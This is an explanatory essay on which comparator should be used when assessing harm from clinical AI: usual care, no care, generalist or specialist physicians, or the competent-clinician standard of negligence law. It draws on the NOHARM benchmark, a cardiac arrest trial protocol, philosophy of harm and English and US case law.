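# What clinical AI should be compared with when its harm is assessed

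## Why a harm assessment needs a comparator

Clinical AI is software that does or supports part of the work of medicine, such as reading a scan, warning a ward that a patient is getting worse, or answering a doctor's question about treatment or a patient's question about a symptom. Most systems assist a clinician, who looks at the output and decides what to do. Some are autonomous, so their output takes effect without a clinician reviewing it. All of them make mistakes, so hospitals, regulators, courts and patients want to know whether a given system does harm. They can disagree about this even when they accept the same account of its mistakes.

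People can disagree about whether a clinical AI causes harm because they are comparing it with different alternatives. The alternative used to judge the AI's results is called the comparator. It might be the same ward without the AI's warnings, or a doctor reading the same scan. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same patients under that alternative. Nobody can observe it, since each patient goes through only one course of care. Researchers estimate it indirectly, by following similar patients who had the alternative or by giving doctors the same written cases as the AI.

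An error count alone doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, cites an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that runs in hundreds of US hospitals. At a large academic center, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. A tool with that record may be harmful, but it could also help patients, depending on how many the staff would have overlooked without it. Suppose a hospital has 300 patients with sepsis in a year, and the staff would recognize 250 of them in time without an alert. The alert misses 200 patients but catches 20 of the 50 whom the staff would have overlooked. If it changes nothing else, it helps those 20 people. But if the staff also come to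 treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and overlook 40 patients whom they would otherwise have caught, the hospital ends up 20 patients worse off than without the alert, even though the alert's own error count is the same.

Good scores mislead in the same way. A common measure of a prediction tool is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that an AUC of 0.85 looks impressive on its own, but less so when the hospital already has a free risk score with an AUC of 0.83.

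Assessing harm of omission also requires a comparator. This kind of harm comes from leaving out a needed action, such as a critical test. The missing test harms the patient only relative to a course of care that would have included it. Harm of commission, which comes from taking a wrong action such as prescribing a drug that is dangerous for the patient, can occur whatever the alternatives were.

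### What the AI can be compared with

The most obvious comparator is usual care, meaning the care patients in a given place would actually get without the AI. When the AI assists a clinician, usual care is the same clinician working unaided. It may be no care at all for someone who turns to a chatbot because they can't get an appointment.

*Better Together* (2025), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, describes a randomized trial that compared physicians using a chatbot with physicians using only conventional resources. Both groups wrote answers to hypothetical cases. Raters saw potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of the chatbot group's answers and 5.3% of the comparison group's. The groups were nearly identical in potential for severe harm. Without the 5.3% figure, a reader could easily attribute the 3.7% to the chatbot.

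Clinical AI can also be compared with a clinician other than the one who would have treated the patient, such as the average clinician or the competent clinician. The average clinician represents the mean performance of some sample of clinicians, and can differ greatly from the competent clinician, whose conduct the law treats as the minimum acceptable.

A more demanding comparator is the best available care, meaning the most effective proven care. "Available" can mean either available somewhere in the world or available to the patients in question. Finally, instead of using a comparison group, an assessor can set a fixed level of accuracy that the system has to reach.

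### Four decisions that call for a harm assessment

At least four different decisions can depend on whether a clinical AI system is harmful, and evidence that settles one may be no use for another.

A hospital deciding whether to deploy a system wants to know what will change for its own patients, and it can find out how they fare now. A regulator deciding whether to license the same system has a harder job in one respect, because it must make one ruling for both hospitals with excellent specialists and clinics with none.

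When an injured patient asks whether somebody wronged them, the decision concerns past conduct toward that one patient. A court compares that conduct with the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a clinician. A hospital may therefore owe compensation to someone it injured even if it had every reason to deploy a system that lowered deaths overall.

When a purchasing committee has decided to buy an AI tool and is choosing which one, the comparator is the other products on the market or a free risk score. A vendor's first place in a ranking matters to this committee, but it is of little use to a hospital still deciding whether to deploy AI, because the ranked products could all be worse than the care its patients already get, or all better.

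### One benchmark, several verdicts

A group of physicians and data scientists centered on Stanford and Harvard built NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) to test medical advice from AI systems. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and a full revision followed in July 2026 with newer models and a much larger study of physicians. The revision is unusually useful for studying comparators because it includes several on the same set of cases.

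The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question and the specialist answers from the patient's record. The team picked 149 candidates from 4,356 such exchanges, altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, and kept 100, ten in each of ten specialties. Specialists had to approve both the case and the recommended answer. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and the question is whether she can continue treatment, as she wants to.

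For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, mostly by asking eight language models for both good and bad suggestions and then merging duplicates. This left 4,249 actions across the 100 cases, including tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

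A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not, so recommending it is a harm of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mark the action as uncertain. Distance from the midpoint gives the severity: 1 and 9 are severe, 2 and 8 moderate, 3 and 7 mild. An error counts as severe only if all three raters rated it severe, and otherwise it counts as moderate. Language models then graded each system by matching its free-text advice against the list of rated actions. Their grades agreed with physicians' grades about as closely as the physicians' grades agreed with each other.

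The main analysis covered 20 general-purpose or medical language models and four commercial tools for clinicians, which base their answers on searches of medical literature and guidelines. Depending on the system, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical "Do Nothing" response, which recommended no action in any case and carried potential for severe harm in 37% of them. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) lists the rate for each system.

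| Group | Share of cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Tools for clinicians | 2.9% (AMBOSS LiSA), 4.8% (Doximity Ask), 5.1% (OpenEvidence), 5.4% (Glass Health) |
| OpenAI | 8.9% (GPT-5.5), 9.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 9.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 12.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 14.4% (MedGemma 27B), 15.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 21.4% (MedGemma 1.5 4B) |
| Anthropic | 13.6% (Claude Fable 5), 14.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), 15.3% (Claude Sonnet 5), 15.4% (Claude Opus 4.8), 16.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
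| Chinese developers | 14.8% (Qwen3.5 397B), 15.3% (Kimi K2.5), 15.4% (Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek R1), 16.4% (GLM 5.1), 19.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| xAI and Meta | 20.9% (Grok 4.3), 24.6% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| "Do Nothing" | 37% |

These are ratings of potential harm, not counts of injured patients. No patients were treated based on the answers, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as real-world event rates. The answers were scored as if a doctor would follow them without adding anything, though a sensible doctor would fill some of the gaps. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

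The absolute level of harm measured also depends a good deal on the benchmark. In an earlier version, according to the trade outlet PPC Land, AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases. By July 2026, the product's figure was 2.9% of cases. The drop does not show a fourfold gain in safety, because the team had revised the benchmark and the unit of counting was different, though the product may also have improved. Comparisons within one version are more reliable because every system faces the same cases and the same strict grader.

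So take one system, GPT-5.4, at 9.8%, and change only the comparator.

The system had potential for severe harm in about 27 fewer cases per 100 than doing nothing. Doing nothing cannot involve a wrong action, so its 37% consists entirely of omissions. In about 37 of every 100 cases, there was at least one step that all three raters thought it would be severely harmful to skip. In the other 63, a system could do severe harm only by recommending something wrong, and a patient who received such advice would have been safer with none. The difference of 27 doesn't show whether there were any such patients, and formal measures of harm differ on how to count them.

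It is less clear who would get nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude from the 37% that one must also consider "the harm of maintaining the status quo." In these cases, though, the status quo was a primary care doctor who had already noticed the problem and written to a specialist. Without a reply, that doctor would still have done something, and probably several of the right things. "Do Nothing" better represents a person with no doctor to ask, although such a person would be unlikely to type in a summary as orderly as these. The meaning of "nothing" can also be uncertain. If nobody acts on the question about the woman with melanoma, it is unclear whether her next infusion goes ahead.

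Generalist physicians are a more realistic comparator. The earlier version of the benchmark relied on ten internists. For a randomized study, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 board-certified physicians across the United States, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine, and gave each six of the cases. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, in an order that varied between physicians. They wrote a management plan for each case, and the same grader scored all 606 plans.

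The main outcome was an F1 score, not the rate of severe harm. F1 combines precision (how much of the advice was right) and recall (how much of the right advice was included) as 2PR/(P + R), so a plan with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. Severe errors weigh 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times as much. The team chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, not because they reflect how much worse a severe injury is. A difference in F1 between physicians and a model therefore cannot be converted into a number of patients spared harm.

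Physicians scored modestly higher with access to AI than without it, both when they had GPT-5.4 and when they could choose their own resources. Frontier models, including GPT-5.4, scored higher working alone than the physicians they assisted. The gap between physicians who used an AI tool and those who did not was wider than the gain from access, but the users may have been better doctors to start with or may have sought help on different cases. Judging from the chat transcripts, the gains from access may have been small because physicians sent fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of the model's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Had they adopted all of those suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

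Comparison with generalists still favors GPT-5.4, in two ways. Generalists did better with it than without it, which matters for deciding whether to give it to them as an assistant. Models of its class, working alone, also did better than generalists, which is relevant to whether such a model should advise without a generalist. One result does not guarantee the other. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial in which a language model alone beat both groups of physicians, but physicians with access to it did no better than those without.

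Comparing GPT-5.4 with the specialists' own answers reverses the verdict. The specialists' ratings define the right response in NOHARM, so advice that matched them perfectly would have a severe-harm rate of zero. In about one case in ten, GPT-5.4 either left out something that all three raters thought essential or recommended something that they all thought dangerous. By this comparison, a patient who gets GPT-5.4's advice instead of a specialist's is worse off. But the zero rate makes the specialists look better than they would in practice. Three specialists rated a ready-made list for each case, while only the generalists had to write a plan from scratch for grading. A specialist answering between appointments would presumably forget things too.

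A fixed limit on harm would pass or fail a tool without considering what other care its patients could get. If a health system accepted only tools with potential for severe harm in fewer than 10% of cases, GPT-5.4 would narrowly pass. If the limit were 5%, it would fail, as would every other system in the table except AMBOSS LiSA and Doximity Ask. These results would be the same whether patients had a specialist down the corridor or no doctor within a day's travel.

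All 24 systems did better than doing nothing, so a buyer needs to compare them with each other. GPT-5.4 looks weak beside the tools for clinicians, which as a group outperformed the leading general models, but Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) describes the dispute over a study that found frontier models ahead of OpenEvidence. The order among the four clinical tools is even less certain. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement, puts its own product first, while Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity Ask came first. AMBOSS LiSA did have the lowest rate of severe harm, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four. With only 100 underlying cases, they could easily have missed a real gap of two or three percentage points.

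## The case for comparing with care as it would be without the AI

When a hospital turns on a sepsis alert, its patients get care with the alert instead of the care they would have had without it. The best argument for comparing the alert with usual care is that this change is the only effect of the hospital's decision. If the alert misses a case that the staff would have missed anyway, the decision did not harm that patient, even if the miss looks bad in the alert's record. An expert's performance or a target accuracy describes care that the patient may never have been able to get.

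By the same reasoning, rejecting an AI tool can harm patients. If a committee rejects an alert because it misses too many cases, but the alert would have caught people whom the staff overlook, some of those people will die who would otherwise have lived. The committee may still feel it has kept patients safe, and nobody counts those deaths as errors because the software that could have prevented them was never in use.

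### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

Philosophers call the underlying idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines an event as harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one most similar to ours. So an AI system's wrong reading of a scan harms a patient if she would have fared better without that reading.

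One well-known difficulty concerns pre-empted causes, which would have done the same damage if another cause had not done it first. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which sounds wrong. Medicine has many similar cases, such as when an AI system misses a tumor, the patient dies of it, and the radiologist whom the system replaced would have missed it too.

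Hanna answers by separating overall harm from pro tanto harm, which counts against an event even if other effects outweigh it. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive, but beneficial overall. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it and the cannonball belong to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future. It isn't harmful overall, unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. Missing the tumor is likewise pro tanto harmful but not harmful overall. The miss is a good reason to improve the software, but replacing the radiologist left this patient no worse off.

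In a harder case, Bobby Knight, furious at a philosopher, chokes him. Knight has had anger management training, and without it he would have dismembered the man, so the account implies that the choking was a benefit. Hanna accepts that implication if Knight couldn't control himself. If Knight acted freely, Hanna compares the choking instead with what would have happened if Knight hadn't tried to hurt the man at all. This revision assumes that someone who acts freely could have done otherwise, which is disputed.

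Hospital managers could do something similar by dismissing their night radiologists to save money, installing an AI reader, and then pointing out that it is better than leaving scans unread until morning. They would be right, but the scans would otherwise go unread only because they had dismissed the radiologists. The analogy with Knight is loose, since the managers don't intend to hurt anyone. Still, it suggests comparing the AI reader with the night service they chose to end.

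The account also has trouble with omissions. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

Hanna replies that the account doesn't turn every withheld benefit into a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest alternative may be one where he never had the idea, and Robin has no Batmobile either way. But if Batman would have handed over the clubs had he not changed his mind, Hanna accepts that the change harmed Robin a little. Preventing a benefit can certainly be harmful, as when someone steals a medicine on its way to a dying patient. Feit reaches a similar conclusion in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), treating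 such cases as "preventive harm". Klocksiem, in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), instead separates the question of whether harm exists from that of who is responsible for it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg dispute this approach in *Doing Harm*.

On Hanna's view, then, a hospital that was about to launch an effective sepsis alert and canceled it has probably harmed the patients the alert might have saved, but a hospital that has never considered such an alert hasn't obviously harmed them.

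Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, makes a broader objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful act nor true that he wouldn't have been. This objection seems to apply to clinical AI. Whether an unaided doctor would have caught a particular cancer could depend on who was on shift and how tired they were, and there may be no fact of the matter. Hanna allows that claims about what people would *probably* have done could still be true. Such claims are enough for a hospital, which needs to know how often its staff catch such cancers, but they are less help to a patient trying to prove what would have happened to her.

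### Choosing the default

"Without the AI" can mean several things. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn the account into a formula. They point out that the account's usual wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing, and think it more natural to measure harm against a named default action or policy. A policy is a rule covering many situations, such as calling an emergency team whenever a patient's warning score passes a threshold. They suggest measuring the harm a drug does against a placebo, and the harm done by negligent medical decisions against a standard clinical policy.

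The choice of comparison can determine whether a clinical AI is judged to have caused harm. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice at midnight. It tells him to see his doctor in the morning, and he dies at four. If he would otherwise have gone to bed, the chatbot made no difference. If he would have called a nurse line that sends an ambulance for that kind of pain, the chatbot's advice may have led to his death. When a health service has just replaced its nurse line with the chatbot, the nurse line is plainly the right default comparison.

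Richens and colleagues' negligence example also shows how easily an assessor can end up comparing a tool with something other than usual care. A standard clinical policy describes what clinicians are supposed to do, which may differ from what the staff of a particular clinic actually do. If nurses skip half the recommended checks, a tool that skips a quarter of them improves on usual care but still falls short of the policy. An assessor who chooses the policy as the default is applying a norm rather than predicting what would have happened without the tool.

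If the assessor chooses the default, what counts as harm may seem to be the assessor's choice too. The philosopher Alastair Norcross more or less accepts this. In Hanna's summary, Norcross holds that conversational context determines the appropriate alternative, so harm can't play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross. Thieme instead argues in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* that situations raise particular questions, and that only some alternatives are directly relevant to those questions.

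Thieme's approach suits clinical AI well, because a hospital deciding whether to install a tool and a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent are asking different questions. The assessor should also name the default before seeing any results, because a vendor who could choose it afterward would have an incentive to choose the weakest.

### The care a tool displaces

For a health system, this means comparing a tool with the care it would displace. In November 2025, the American Heart Association, a US medical charity, published a science advisory titled *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025). According to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the advisory recommends testing AI tools in real-world settings against the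 care they would displace. It warns against using an artificially standardized comparator, which may not resemble any hospital's actual practice.

The care that AI displaces varies between hospitals, so this advice is hard for hospitals to follow. In its announcement, the American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey in which only 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had validated it on local data before deployment. A hospital that hasn't checked how a tool performs on its own patients can hardly know whether the tool does better than its staff. But *Top Things to Know*, St. Laurent's (2025) summary of the advisory, acknowledges that existing evaluation frameworks are often burdensome, particularly for health systems with fewer resources. Usual care in those systems is also likely to differ most from care in the hospitals that publish studies.

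Researchers often leave usual care out as well. Health technology assessment, which many public bodies use to decide what is worth paying for, requires a comparator. Yet the *Scoping Meta-Review of Methods Used to Assess Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices* looked at reviews of AI for heart failure and found that only 21% included current clinical practice among the comparators. Comparisons with other algorithms or with conventional statistics were more common.

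Even a study that includes usual care can handle it badly. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue that AI tools should be compared with both current practice and simpler rules. Their example is OVISS, a study of an AI model for deciding when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. Using records of more than 14,000 patients, the study projected 19% lower odds of death under the model than under the doctors' actual decisions. It also compared the model with simple rules, one of which looked for low blood pressure 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues consider such rules clinically irrelevant because current guidelines and evidence favor starting earlier, and they suggest six hours as a fairer cutoff.

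Real doctors were the right comparator, but the evidence from the comparison was weak. Nobody had treated patients on the model's advice, so the researchers had to estimate from old records how patients would have fared if doctors had followed it. Murray and colleagues warn that fairly small unmeasured differences between patients could have influenced the result. They also note that randomized trials of this type of drug offer only low-certainty evidence that it reduces deaths.

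### Why a cardiac arrest trial chose usual care

Kim and colleagues' paper is the protocol for VITAL-MD, a randomized trial at four South Korean teaching hospitals. The tool, DeepCARS, uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. The hospitals had conventional early warning scores and a rapid response team for deteriorating patients. DeepCARS replaced the scores, while the team and its procedures stayed the same. The hospitals switched one at a time, in random order, over a year, so each hospital's results with DeepCARS can be compared with its own results before the switch.

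The investigators considered two other comparators, no monitoring and a sham device. They rejected both, partly because professional bodies endorse monitoring and it would be wrong to withhold it from patients at risk. They also wanted to measure what the tool adds to the care patients would otherwise receive. A sham, such as a screen showing meaningless scores, might help separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of drawing attention to a patient, but hospitals deciding whether to buy DeepCARS are not choosing between it and a sham.

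The difference could be large. Kim and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 67 of every 1,000 high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and 40 would with the tool. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure with no monitoring is 90. DeepCARS would then appear to prevent 50 arrests per 1,000 when compared with no monitoring, although the old scores were already preventing 23 of them. A worse tool, with 75 arrests per 1,000, would also look like a success, but any of the four hospitals that installed it would have eight more arrests per 1,000 high-risk patients than before.

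The design makes the comparison fairer in two ways. DeepCARS calculated scores during the usual-care period too, but clinicians couldn't see them, so the investigators can identify the same kind of high-risk patient before and after the switch. The investigators also set the alert thresholds to produce about as many alerts as the existing system, so any improvement shouldn't come simply from more alerts.

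The ethical argument is weaker than it first appears, because Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the evidence, which concluded that conventional scores and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. Usual care is still the right comparator for these hospitals, because their patients would get it whether or not it works, but improving on it may not be much of an achievement.

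The result will also be hard to apply to hospitals with fewer resources. The investigators assessed six hospitals and excluded two because they had discontinued their rapid response systems under financial pressure. At those two, there might be no team to respond to an alert. The first results are due in 2027. Some authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, though independent statisticians are doing the analysis.

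### When the alternative is nothing

People often defend an imperfect tool by saying that its users have no other care. The NOHARM results seem to support this argument, but only for problems that a doctor had thought worth sending to a specialist. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have something that will clear up by itself, and bad advice can only leave them worse off.

The defense also depends on users really getting "nothing" without the AI. In an invented example, severe harm comes to 5% of people who get no care, 3% of those who follow a chatbot's advice and 1% of those who see a doctor. If 800 of the chatbot's 1,000 users would otherwise have had no care and 200 would have seen a doctor, 42 would come to severe harm without the chatbot and 30 with it. If only 300 would have had no care and the other 700 would have seen a doctor, 22 would come to severe harm without the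 chatbot, so using it would add 8 cases. At these rates, the chatbot reduces harm only if more than half its users would otherwise have had no care.

So the argument can hold for a tool used in a village with no clinic but fail for the same tool when anyone in a city can download it, even if some city users have no doctor. It also can't justify choosing a poor tool when a better one costs the same.

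### A deficient status quo

Critics object to treating the absence of care as a given. The psychiatrist Eric Reinhart argues in an essay for *The Guardian*, quoted in HealthExec's *Artificial superintelligence* (2025), that "the real alternative to our present is political, not technological." Reinhart wants investment in the caregiving workforce, stronger public health and social care, and a larger welfare state. If usual care is the comparator, the more a government neglects a region, the easier it is to justify putting software there. Bioethics Today's *Bridging the Gap* makes a less political version of the objection, warning that many problems in health care don't need AI or have better solutions.

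One reply is that judging a tool harmless doesn't mean endorsing the conditions in which people use it. Hanna insists that the counterfactual account identifies harms, and that how much those harms matter morally is a question for the rest of moral theory. A chatbot can leave villagers better off while their government wrongs them by offering nothing else. Calling the chatbot harmful to criticize the government would mislead the villagers about whether to use it.

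The complaint about money is itself a counterfactual comparison. Suppose a hospital can spend the same sum on an AI tool that would prevent 12 deaths a year or on extra nurses who would prevent 20. The tool would save 12 lives a year compared with leaving the ward as it is, but eight fewer than hiring the nurses. If the hospital would otherwise hire the nurses, an assessor who compares the tool only with the unchanged ward is using the wrong baseline.

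How well this answers Reinhart depends on who is deciding. A villager with a phone can't reform the health service, and a charity whose grant covers only software can't hire nurses. For both, no care may be an accurate default. A health ministry that could staff the village clinic and chooses not to is closer to the managers who dismissed their night radiologists, and it shouldn't use the empty clinic as an excuse. But training doctors takes years, and people will fall ill in the meantime. The ministry could reasonably compare the chatbot with no care when deciding what to do this year, and with a staffed clinic when planning its ten-year budget.

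## The case for comparing with a competent clinician

The case for comparing AI with a competent clinician starts from the principle that patients are entitled to competent care, whoever or whatever provides it. When usual care is the comparator, an AI reader that makes slightly fewer errors than a hospital's careless radiologists counts as an improvement. A patient whose tumor both would have missed could fairly object that she should have had better care than either would have provided.

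One reason to compare clinical AI with a competent clinician is that patients can't check the quality of their care. Someone who arrives at an emergency department can't tell whether the doctor is skilled or in her first week. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts hold everyone who does a job to the same standard, whatever their temperament or experience, and that this lets people rely on strangers. The argument is even stronger for software, because patients often don't know that an AI system has read their scan, and they can't pick a different one. If a hospital could lower the standard of care it owed patients by replacing a doctor with a program, their protection would depend on a purchase in which they had no say.

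### What an injured patient has to prove

Courts have spent decades working out what competent care means, mostly in negligence cases. A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The clinician must have owed the patient a duty of care, which normally arises from treating her, and must have breached it by falling below the standard of care. The breach must have caused an injury for which courts award compensation. A doctor is therefore not liable for carelessness that causes no injury, or for a death that occurs despite competent care. In England, the patient must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

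The English test for breach of duty comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors gave Mr. Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug or anyone to hold him down, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The hospital won. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995) reprints part of the judge's direction, which required "the ordinary skill of an ordinary competent man" rather than the highest expert skill.

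This leaves doctors a lot of discretion. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist hadn't offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a 39-year-old man because he told her he had no pain and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but the cardiologist wasn't negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision. In the judges' example, a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and, with similar support, rules out six has to tell the patient about the other four.

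An assessor who applied *Bolam* to an AI system wouldn't mark its advice wrong merely because most doctors would have advised something else. In the NOHARM benchmark, an error counts as severe only if all three raters judge it severe. That rule is roughly equivalent, although three raters are too few to represent a body of medical opinion.

Taken alone, *Bolam* might let a doctor escape liability if enough colleagues followed the same bad practice. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. If the issue is whether a practice is worth its risks, the experts must have weighed those risks. The judges expected that courts would rarely reject a competent expert's sincere view.

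In *Ian Leslie Marriott and Another v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a judge could reject a defense expert's view of acceptable care. Mr. Marriott fell downstairs in 1984 and was unconscious for perhaps half an hour. The hospital sent him home the next day. About a week after the fall, he still had severe headaches and no appetite. His general practitioner visited, found nothing wrong on neurological tests and recommended painkillers. Four days later he collapsed from bleeding inside the skull, which left him severely disabled. The expert testified that a responsible body of doctors would also have left him at home. According to *Expert witness*, a note by the law firm CMS, the judge could reject this view because the doctor's tests couldn't rule out a bleed and the hospital had equipment readily available that would have found one. Berz reads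 the case as one where even a small chance of such serious harm made it illogical not to refer him. Whether this reasoning will one day oblige doctors to consult AI is a separate dispute.

### From custom to competence in the United States

American courts used to leave the standard even more to the profession. *Regarded as Competent* recounts that for much of the twentieth century, they measured negligence against custom, meaning what physicians in good standing ordinarily did. Courts seldom let other trades set their own standard this way. In 1932, for example, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, though few tugs had them.

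Courts gradually moved away from the custom rule, and in May 2024 members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law that confirms the change (*Torts*, 2024). A restatement summarizes the law but doesn't bind courts, although judges often follow it. This one requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, which can include the state of medical knowledge and the treatments available at the time. Custom is now evidence of the standard of care rather than the standard itself.

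The restatement also lets a provider defend a decision by showing that it followed an authoritative practice guideline. Two members of the institute, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, object that patients don't get the same help when a doctor departs from one. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* is a reply to them. The dispute could matter for AI, since several commercial tools look up guidelines to answer questions. If following a guideline is enough to show competence, such a tool could pass almost automatically, even when the guideline doesn't fit the patient.

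### A minimum and not an average

It would be odd for courts to require average performance rather than a minimum that everyone in a profession can meet. Suppose ten radiologists read the same 100 scans with cancer and each finds a different number, between 80 and 95. If the law required at least the median result, five of the ten would be negligent. If their hospital dismissed those five, the median would rise, and two of the remaining five would then be negligent. Under a rule based on the mean, about half would also be negligent, unless a few readers were much better or worse than the rest.

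The minimum standard of care can be higher than average practice. If nearly all doctors skip a cheap check that would prevent serious injuries, a court can find the average doctor negligent under *Bolitho*.

The standard also concerns conduct, and even competent radiologists miss some cancers, so it can't be set as a percentage for an AI system to beat. An assessor would have to consider whether a competent clinician could have made each of the system's errors.

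Comparing an AI with a competent clinician can reverse the verdict on it. Imagine that, out of 100 cancers, an AI reader misses 8 and a group of radiologists misses 12. Experts review the misses and find that three of the AI's, but only one of the radiologists', were large, obvious tumors that no competent radiologist would overlook. The AI does better than the average clinician because it misses four fewer cancers, but by the standard of a competent clinician it does worse, failing three patients where the radiologists fail one. Someone who believes patients are entitled to competent care will say that those three got less than they were due, and that finding other people's cancers doesn't make up for it.

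I think comparing with a competent clinician works least well where care is either very good or missing altogether. Suppose a hospital replaces excellent radiologists, who find 94 of 100 cancers, with a tool that finds 88, and each of the 12 it misses is one that a competent radiologist might also have missed. The tool passes, although six more patients go undiagnosed. The standard can also be too strict. In a village with no clinic, a chatbot could improve everyone's chances and still count as harmful because its advice falls short of a competent doctor's.

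Courts make some allowance for resources. The restatement refers to similar circumstances, and the ruling in *Marriott* relied on equipment that was readily available, so a village nurse isn't negligent for lacking a CT scanner. But courts still require what a competent person could do with the equipment at hand, and they don't lower the required skill to the level available in the village.

### Breach and causation are separate comparisons

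A court makes two comparisons in a negligence case. To decide on breach, it compares what the clinician did with what a competent clinician would have done. To decide on causation, it compares the patient's outcome with the one she would have had under competent care. A claim can succeed on one and fail on the other.

*Bolitho* is the clearest example. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in the hospital with breathing trouble, and a doctor failed to come when a nurse called, which was an admitted breach. He then suffered a cardiac arrest that a breathing tube would have prevented. The doctor said she wouldn't have put in a tube even if she had come. The court therefore asked first what she would have done, and then whether it would have been negligent not to use a tube. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) quotes the judgment as saying that *Bolam* "has no relevance to the first" question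 but is central to the second. The court believed the doctor and accepted expert evidence that leaving out the tube would have been defensible, so the claim failed on causation.

The second question prevents a defendant from relying on a hypothetical second mistake. If competent care had required a tube, the doctor couldn't have escaped liability by saying that she wouldn't have inserted one. The legal counterfactual differs from usual care in this respect. If an AI system misses a tumor that the radiologist it replaced would also have missed, a court that followed *Bolitho* would ask whether the radiologist's miss would have been negligent. If so, the hospital couldn't use that miss as a defense, and the patient's loss would be measured against the outcome she would have had with a competent reading.

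### When the lost chance is below half

Causation is harder to prove when nobody knows how the patient would have responded to treatment. Suppose an AI reader calls a tumor benign when a competent radiologist would have recognized it as cancer, and treatment starts nine months late. The table gives invented figures for 100 such patients with a treatable cancer and 100 with a more dangerous one, assuming that the delay never saves anyone.

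| Out of 100 patients | Treatable cancer | Dangerous cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if treated promptly | 80 | 40 |
| Survive if treated nine months late | 20 | 10 |
| Die because of the delay | 60 | 30 |
| Die either way | 20 | 60 |
| Families who win damages under the English rule | 80 | 0 |

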